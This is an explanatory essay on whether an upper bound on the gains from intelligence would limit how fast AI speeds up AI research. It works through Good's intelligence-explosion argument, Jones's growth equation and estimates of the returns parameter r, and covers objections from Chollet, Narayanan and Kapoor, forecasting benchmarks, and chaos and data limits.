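# Whether a ceiling on what intelligence can gain would limit how fast AI speeds up research

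## What a ceiling on progress means and what a speed-up means

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research. AI systems now write most of their code, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect these systems to do most of the remaining research work within a few years, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If AI systems become as able as the best human researchers, or more able, will research go faster, or will it only get further before it stalls?

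Some people, including the AI researcher François Chollet, argue that the gains from intelligence have an upper bound, so very capable AI would take research further but wouldn't speed it up for long. Others think each doubling of research effort will keep improving the technology by about the same proportion, which the returns parameter, r, measures. They expect a large speed-up that may reinforce itself. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how smart machines can get in principle with how quickly they will get smarter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions. Answering the first can still leave us knowing very little about the second.

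### Level and pace

The level of progress is how far a field has got, for example how efficient its best algorithm is. The pace of progress is how much the level rises in a year.

A field that gains 1 unit a year will gain 10 units in ten years. If someone has one very good idea at the start, worth 5 units, and nothing else changes, the field will gain 15 units in that time. This is a one-time jump, because the field still gains 1 unit a year afterward. If the field instead doubles its pace, it will gain 20 units in ten years.

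| | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years to reach 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| One-time jump of 5 | 8 | 15 | 25 | 7 |
| Doubled pace | 6 | 20 | 40 | 6 |

For the first five years the jump looks better, which is one reason early results from a new research tool are hard to interpret. If there is a hard ceiling at 12, a level that no amount of effort or intelligence can pass, neither change takes the field beyond it, but both still get the field there much sooner. So the existence of a ceiling is not in itself an argument against a speed-up. Where the ceiling is and how fast the field moves toward it both matter.

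A one-time doubling of the pace of research is also different from a pace that keeps rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with the photocopier. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's own staff develop the next copier. This was technically a feedback loop, but it died out almost immediately and left research slightly faster than before. For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement has to lead to another at least as large, many times over.

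Whether progress appears to speed up or reach a ceiling can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same progress is exponential. The choice of measure can also create an apparent ceiling. As a system improves, the share of questions it gets right cannot pass 100 per cent, but the average time between its mistakes can grow without limit.

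### Where a limit can sit

A limit on the level is a hard ceiling, which might come from physics, the type of chip or algorithm in use, or gaps in the training data. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system.

A limit on reach is specific to a researcher or AI system, and means that some ideas are too hard for it to find, however long it works. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticizes the standard economic model of research for leaving this out. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

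A limit on the pace of progress delays ideas without putting any of them out of reach. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory. They must identify a change, build it, test it, and repeat. Without a good enough simulator, adding engineers can't eliminate the time these rounds take. Better tools might later allow a much quicker redesign, so the constraint doesn't imply a final limit on how good the factory can get.

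In practice, limits on progress differ in what would overcome them. Nothing helps against a hard ceiling. If a problem is too hard for current researchers, a more capable researcher can solve it, but adding more researchers of the same ability may not help. If a slow experiment is holding up the research, more capable researchers still have to wait for the result.

### Good's argument, and where it can fail

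The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for a runaway speed-up in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

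The passage is very short and leaves a step unstated, namely that the process repeats. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the reasoning. In the version that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans build a machine that is more intelligent than they are.
2. That machine is better than humans at designing machines. Since humans designed it, it can design something better than itself.
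3. Its successor can do the same, and so can the successor's successor.
4. After enough rounds, there are machines far beyond human intelligence.

Step 2 nearly follows from the definition, but step 3 needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a 10 per cent gain in one generation might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Diminishing returns alone would then limit the total gain to about 21 per cent, even though every generation would still be more intelligent than the last.

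A hard ceiling on intelligence would stop the repetition in step 3. But it defeats the conclusion only if it is fairly close to human ability, since a ceiling far above us would end the explosion after it had happened. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. Neither proves that the ceiling is far above us, and a field of research could run out of useful discoveries even if intelligence could keep increasing. Both sides of the debate accept that some ceiling exists. Even Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of an explosion very seriously, say that physical and computational limits must eventually end it.

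A limit on reach is also a reason to doubt step 3, but a different one. Better machines are possible, but the current machine cannot find their design. Chalmers considers a human version of this, which he calls "failure of takeoff", where we cannot build anything cleverer than ourselves, and he doubts it. The same thing could happen to later machines. Each new machine can find harder ideas than the last one could, but the next improvement is also likely to be harder to find, so the chain continues only while reach grows fast enough to keep up with the difficulty.

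A limit on pace doesn't refute any of the four steps, but it does rule out the explosion. The argument includes no dates, so Chalmers needs a separate premise, that the later machines will run on much faster hardware, to conclude that the later steps come quickly. An old example by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff shows how much the pace matters. AIs doing research take two years to work out how to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years, by which point speed has gone to infinity. If no round can take less than three months, because somebody has to make the chips, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months. After that, the AIs get four doublings a year, and the growth rate never rises again.

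Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and considers it very unlikely that anyone can push it close to zero. He finds it plausible that AI research will speed up as machines take over from people, settle at a fast but steady rate of growth, and later flatten out as it nears some ceiling. Both sides of the debate would recognise part of this picture, since it includes a ceiling as well as a period, possibly a very eventful one, in which research moves far faster than it does today.

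### Three ways to add research effort

Research effort is the work that people and AI systems put into research. The usual unit is the researcher-equivalent, so an AI system that does the work of ten human researchers counts as ten. AI can add to the total by running more copies, thinking faster, or thinking better.

Copies are the easiest to quantify. Chan and colleagues start from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. An AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person an eight-hour day. That works out to 20 million researcher-equivalents, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate gives only a rough idea of scale, because it assumes that AI of expert ability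 would cost no more to run than today's systems and it counts computing that now serves customers.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes a scenario used in interviews with AI researchers, in which each employee of an AI company is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. Together they supply 900 times the mental labour. Nine hundred copies at ordinary speed would supply the same amount, but would be less useful for work that must be done in sequence. If a problem takes ten steps of a week each, and every step needs the answer to the one before, 900 ordinary researchers still need ten weeks, while a single researcher at 30 times the speed finishes in under two and a half days. But if each step is an experiment that occupies a computer for a week, both need ten weeks. The researchers interviewed expected something like this last case,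 with computing power for experiments as the likely bottleneck, the input that limits research however plentiful the others are.

Better thinking is the hardest to convert into researcher-equivalents, because it makes new problems solvable, which extra hours may not do. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, who won a 1999 game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the other side, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. The example is limited, because voting is a poor way to pool what a crowd knows and research laboratories don't work that way. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies of a system makes no single copy more intelligent, though a large organisation of them might still be much more capable collectively. Nobody yet knows how far a group of near-identical minds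 can go beyond what one of them can do.

The same increase in research effort can speed up progress by different amounts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) argues that the speed-up in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A thousandfold rise in effort could therefore transform one field but barely speed up another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a very rough calculation that suggests the gains in AI research so far are too small to sustain acceleration.

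### Forecasts and time to respond

This disagreement is part of the reason forecasts of AI diverge so widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon compress six years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into two. Their estimate rose to 18 per cent for scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The question was about whether the pace would triple, so a forecaster could think it likely and still believe in a ceiling.

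A large speed-up also doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, there is no such loop and training runs have stopped growing, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches the human total. Over that decade, it rises about ten-million-fold, while the number of human researchers grows by around half. They think this would be enough for a century of technological progress in a decade. That conclusion depends heavily on how well research effort converts into faster progress, which the other side disputes.

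If they are right, the trouble is that other things do not keep pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its real pace. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Some delays are legal. The US Food and Drug Administration must give 15 days' public notice of its advisory committee meetings, and at ten times the pace, researchers would do 150 days' worth of work in that time. Other delays are physical. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time.

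## The view that returns to research effort stay steady

People who expect AI to keep speeding up research mostly accept that ideas get harder to find. They focus on how quickly the difficulty rises compared with how quickly AI adds research effort. They compare the two rates using an equation that economists developed to explain countries' economic growth.

### Jones's equation

In an influential growth model from 1990, a country that doubled its number of researchers would double its growth rate. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts predictions of this kind, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation is:

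dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of progress and dA/dt is the pace. L is the research effort at that moment, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work, an effect called "stepping on toes."

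The exponent β (beta) measures fishing-out. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is zero, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles. The field can keep its old growth rate by hiring, but if λ is 0.6, it needs 78 per cent more researchers for every doubling.

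### What stays steady

The equation has an exact solution, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive by collecting the terms in A on one side and adding up over time:

A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (cumulative effort)

A₀ is the starting level, and cumulative effort is the running total of L^λ. Once A is far above A₀, it is roughly proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. Returns are steady in the sense that each further doubling of cumulative effort then multiplies A by about the same factor.

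Output per researcher still falls. Suppose β is 1, there is no stepping on toes, and a field has used 100 researcher-years so far. The next 100 double its level of technology, the doubling after that takes 200, and the one after that takes 400. One more researcher-year improves the technology by 1 per cent at the start and by about an eighth of 1 per cent at the end.

When researchers step on each other's toes, the gain from doubling total effort also depends on how the effort doubles. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. If a team of constant size works until its total effort has doubled, the level rises fourfold. If the total doubles because the team has been growing exponentially, as research fields usually have, the level rises only 2.3-fold, or 1.2 doublings. This number of doublings is the returns parameter r, which equals λ/β.

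For a field in steady exponential growth, the growth rate of the level is therefore r times the growth rate of research effort. With only human researchers, this eventually ties progress to population, since the number of researchers can't outgrow the number of people forever. In later work, Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20 per cent of US economic growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from better education, better allocation of resources, and a rising share of effort going into research. Those sources can't grow without limit either, but AI could supply research effort that doesn't depend on population.

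### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently their software uses computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers. So L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing hardware. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A software intelligence explosion is defined with C held fixed, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement adds researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, and uses up easy ideas, which lowers it through β. Progress therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

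Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If this second pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. Returns diminish in both cases, but progress speeds up only when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

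Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, instead of the ratio λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 under the same condition, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

### A worked example

In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, that factor is 0.933, and infinitely many doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, the level would become infinite after about seven and a half years. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before, and the level never becomes infinite.

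It would take a while to tell those futures apart, even though they sound very different. The table shows how long ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take if the first takes six months. The last column gives the pace in doublings per year.

| | r | Time for ten doublings | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the research, λ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 years | 2 times |
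| AI does the research, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 7 years | 1/2 |
| Fixed number of human researchers | – | 37 years | 1/32 |

All three rows use β = 0.5. In this example, whether there is a feedback loop matters more than whether r is above or below 1. Even with r below 1, progress can be very fast for a while if automation starts with a large jump in research effort. Eth and Davidson give a case where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year brings about five years' worth of progress at the 2025 rate, the second year about one and a half, and the third about one.

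### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the level by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues do this for the US economy, using figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so r was about 0.27. If AI software were like the economy as a whole, the feedback loop would fade quickly.

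The estimates for software are much higher. Eth and Davidson collected the following values, all but the last of them from Epoch AI's work.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
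| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant to modern AI. Epoch AI measured the level of image recognition by how little computing power it took to train a system to a given standard, and research effort by the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The 90 per cent range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. The last figure in the table, 4, is a much rougher estimate. It is the median type of algorithm's efficiency gain on large problems, 28 per cent a year, divided by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, around 7 per cent a year.

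Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is about 1 to 4 for AI software. Their estimate allows for improvements that the measurements miss. Techniques applied after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so might entirely new capabilities. These adjustments are plausible, but they are judgements, and they account for much of the range.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The other two ranges are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7.

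Chan and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence in September 2026, conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they stress that the data are limited. They average the estimates for Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent rate for training efficiency. On these assumptions, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months AI progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

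That timeline also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. If r stays the same but λ is 1, so that researchers neither help nor hinder each other, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. If λ is 0.6, so that researchers get in each other's way, it takes about three years, and the software has to become roughly a million times better, compared with about 360 times in Chan and colleagues' version. A low λ therefore delays the speed-up and makes it more likely that progress reaches a ceiling first.

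λ and β are hard to estimate separately. When effort and level both grow exponentially, the data show little more than their ratio. Erdil and colleagues find that research effort and productivity in the US rose so closely together that 67 years of figures give about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent data points would. They can't even rule out statistically that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. It would be odd if research had no effect on technology, so it's more likely that the figures count the wrong research.

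Counting the right research is difficult in AI too. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort on language models by the number of papers on language processing, but important ideas came from other fields. The transformer, the design behind current language models, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision. The true r is higher than the estimate if the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, and lower if it grew faster.

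To avoid relying on papers, Ho and Whitfill also make an estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models rose roughly threefold. Weighting computing power at two thirds of research input, its approximate share of spending, gives an r just below 1. But in a software intelligence explosion the hardware would stay fixed, so only labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill show that, under a standard assumption about how labour and computing power combine, this cuts every estimate to a third of its value. Even the highest central value, 1.9, falls to about 0.6. This is the most serious objection to the published estimates, though its strength depends on how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments.

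Chan and colleagues note that part of what looks like a return to research may be a return to more computing power, because the historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly and some software improvements help only at large scale. Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as merely several ordinary ones. The estimates for AI also measure how efficiently developers can train AI systems, while the feedback loop depends most directly on how efficiently those systems run. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two.

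### What the equation leaves out

Jones's equation has no ceiling. A larger β makes progress harder, but even if β were 10, every doubling of cumulative effort would raise the level by about 7 per cent. In a field with a hard ceiling, the gain from each doubling would shrink toward zero as the level approached the ceiling.

Eth and Davidson accept that there is a ceiling, because a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. Once that program is found, r would be zero, and it must fall below 1 at some earlier point. Returns can therefore stay steady only for a stretch of progress, and the argument for an explosion works only if that stretch extends well beyond the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

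Past data can't show how long the stretch is. Mathematicians often add a ceiling to exponential growth by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/M), where A is the technology's current level and M is the ceiling. When a technology is at a thousandth of its ceiling, this slows growth by only 0.1 per cent, far too little to notice in the data. At a tenth of the ceiling the slowdown is 10 per cent, and at half it is 50 per cent. A ceiling doesn't have to act this way, but if it does, several more doublings could follow the historical trend before anyone saw a clear sign of the ceiling.

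The infinite level in the worked example also comes partly from the form of the equation. Ord shows that if the pace is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If the pace is instead proportional to A times its logarithm, the growth rate keeps rising, but the level is finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. A model that predicts one can still be accurate for many doublings, until a limit it leaves out starts to slow growth.

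The equation may also fail for reasons unrelated to ceilings. Economists tested it on inputs and outputs that grew by a few per cent a year, and Ho and Whitfill warn that an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress in an afternoon.

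It is also unclear what A should measure. The feedback loop is simplest when A stands for efficiency, because better software then just means more copies. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a rough lower bound, because the systems could also work on making themselves smarter. Tadepalli models efficiency and capability separately and finds that both must improve fast enough for an explosion, and that an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations.

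## Why the gains from intelligence may be bounded

In Jones's equation, the level of progress can rise forever. Sceptics give several reasons why it can't in reality, or why it would rise far more slowly than the published values of r imply. Some of their arguments are about intelligence itself, and others are that even a perfect mind could not fully predict the world.

### An optimum for learning

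François Chollet has argued against an intelligence explosion for years. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, responded to an early essay of his. He made his case again in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in an essay that Asia Times republished. Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and thinks people mistake it for a quantity like height, which can always increase. He compares raising intelligence to polishing a ball, which hardly changes once it is nearly a perfect sphere.

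The ratio compares what a learner can do with what it needed in order to learn, such as examples, built-in knowledge and computing power. Suppose a person needs 10 examples to learn a new kind of puzzle, and the best possible learner needs 8. No machine, however intelligent, can save more than 2 examples. Chollet accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, perfect recall and unlimited working memory, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

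Even if this ratio has a limit, a learner can achieve more by studying more examples. A machine that needs 10 examples per kind of puzzle, as a person does, will learn a thousand times as many kinds if it studies a thousand times as many examples. In Jones's equation, Chollet's optimum would limit each researcher's productivity, but research effort could still grow, and r would stay the same. So even if Chollet is right about intelligence, AI research could still speed up for a long time because AI researchers kept getting cheaper to run. His argument is a stronger objection to forecasts that rely on each AI system thinking much better than the last.

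The optimum may also depend on the task. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell's blog post replying to Chollet, cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. Towell adds that a notebook can store 500 facts but doesn't let anyone think about them all together, since conscious thought handles only about seven items at a time. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, works with thousands of interacting parts together, and it succeeded where people had struggled for decades. That is good evidence that machines can find patterns people can't, but not that they learn more efficiently, because AlphaFold trained on a very large database of known proteins. Chollet could attribute its success to the amount of input rather than to a better ratio.

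### Errors that nobody can remove

Even a perfect learner can't predict the toss of a fair coin. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this point to human expertise. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people. Many other tasks, in their view, have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and trained people already make few errors beyond it.

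The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how little room for improvement such a limit can leave. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better and zero is perfect. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent will average 0.25. One who says 60 per cent will average 0.22, and one who knows the true chance will average 0.21. Nobody can beat that average without learning something new about the event. The irreducible error therefore depends on what a forecaster can find out, since an election that looks like a coin toss to someone who hasn't seen the polls may be easier to predict for someone who has.

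Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They say they haven't settled how much credit AI should get for avoiding minor human flaws, such as overconfidence, so the prediction is somewhat imprecise.

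Skilled human forecasters have nearly lost the lead they held over AI in early 2025. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best AI team's scores against the professionals, where a score below zero means the professionals won.

| Contest | AI team's score |
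|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance could easily explain a gap as small as the last one. But four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

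The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which measures AI against "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress, and that the institute expected AI to catch up in November 2026. In July, earlier than expected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

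That result has weaknesses. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with few updates, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is especially about teams. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the prediction-market prices that ForecastBench shows them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked this by comparing 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI systems, with the forecasts of someone who just submitted the market price. 442 sets did significantly worse, and after a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. The two that came closest to beating the price were from the top AI system and the superforecasters,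 who had also seen the prices.

AI has caught up with skilled forecasters on most of the usual kinds of question, but no comparison yet shows it clearly ahead of a good team. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have refuted or soon will. It is too early to say that about forecasting. AI should level off about where it is now if people are already near the limit, and keep improving if they aren't. The latest two Metaculus contests can't settle this, because the change between them is too small to distinguish from luck.

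There is some evidence that forecasts can still improve. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater that did worse than prediction markets on a difficult set of questions. But averaging its forecasts with the market's beat the market alone, so the market price must have left out something predictable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the writer Scott Alexander roughly estimated how much more there is to gain. If a market gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would, on average, give it between 54 and 62 per cent. He based those numbers on analogies with chess and with earlier improvements in forecasting, so they could be far off. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) adds that researchers still need to learn how well AI handles less traditional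 questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Chaos and missing data

Some events are hard to predict even though nothing about them is random. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes, so a tiny error in measuring the present becomes a large error about the future. The time for which a forecast stays useful is roughly:

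useful time = doubling time of the error × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and starts at a thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 20 days, and a million times more precisely adds 40. A more intelligent forecaster can correct mistakes in the model or get more out of the measurements. Once the model is perfect, only better measurements help, and each extra day needs about 41 per cent more precision than the last. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* recounts that Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect", concluded that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent". Weather forecasts have nevertheless kept improving.

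Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A reader commenting on Noahpinion, Smith's newsletter, points out that many machines use simple controllers, which measure how far something has drifted and quickly push it back. In the example above, correcting the system every two days would keep the error from growing beyond twice its starting size. An AI system that can't predict a month ahead might still manage a chemical plant very well, because it can measure and react thousands of times a day.

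Missing data is a different problem. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". If two theories fit every observation so far, no amount of reasoning will show which is true without a new observation.

Intelligence can reduce the number of observations needed, but only down to some minimum. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals works, each is equally likely to be the right one, and a laboratory can test any mixture of them. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing half of them together, keeping whichever half contains the right chemical, and repeating takes at most 10. Even a genius can't guarantee an answer in 9, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. The halving method makes the search about 50 times shorter, but better reasoning can shorten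 it very little further without outside knowledge of chemistry.

For some subjects, even 10 tests may be hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that new knowledge about medicine, economics or society will often require experiments on people or organisations. They doubt that societies will let AI developers rapidly increase the number of these experiments, and they think societies shouldn't.

These limits affect some fields more than others, and AI research may be among the less affected. Sosin makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks reasoning can be "close to godlike" because the problems are fairly regular and people can check the answers. Much of AI research is coding, and researchers can learn new facts about an algorithm by running it. They can therefore get the data they lack, but they have to pay for the computing power and wait for the run to finish.

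### When each improvement helps less

Diminishing returns could slow self-improvement long before AI reached any limit. The computer scientist Ed Felten illustrated this in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre. Good assumed that a more intelligent machine would be much better at designing machines. Felten considered what would happen if the pace of improvement rose only with the logarithm of intelligence:

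dI/dt = k log I

Here I is intelligence and k is a constant. After a long time T, intelligence is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line.

The table compares this with two other assumptions. In each case, intelligence starts at 10 units and first improves by 1 unit a year.

| How the pace depends on intelligence | Years to reach 1,000 units | Units gained per year at the end |
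|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 990 | 1 |
| It rises with the logarithm | 395 | 3 |
| It rises in proportion | 46 | 100 |

In Felten's case, a hundredfold rise in intelligence only triples the pace. That falls short of an explosion, even though the machine improves itself and each improvement helps with the next.

Felten took this case seriously because of computer chess. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line. He thought it "very plausible" that designing machines has similar diminishing returns, but said nobody could know for sure.

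The choice of scale matters a great deal because Elo is logarithmic. As Ord points out, linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again, so a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. If Felten's units of intelligence work like Elo points, then tripling the pace at which the rating rises also triples the percentage growth rate of the odds. The machine's odds of winning would therefore grow faster than exponentially, even though its rating rises barely faster than linearly.

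Changing the scale can't make anything happen sooner, though. The machine in Felten's example still takes 395 years to reach 1,000 units, whichever scale people use to describe it. Ord shows that switching between scales like these also can't change whether growth would reach infinity by a definite date, and Felten's growth never would. The objection therefore means that a straight line on a chart of chess ratings is poor evidence that returns to intelligence are low, but it doesn't prove that they are high. A better test would measure how much sooner a more capable AI system produces its successor. Chess can't provide that test because chess programs don't design their successors.

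Felten regarded this as a question for complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Another reader of Noahpinion argues that for many planning and scheduling problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and the work can double with each item added. A thousand times as much computing power would then handle only about ten more items. But ordinary cases can be much easier than the worst case. A third reader replies that people routinely solve very large cases of Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem of this type. Boolean satisfiability also has one of the highest values of r in Eth and Davidson's list.

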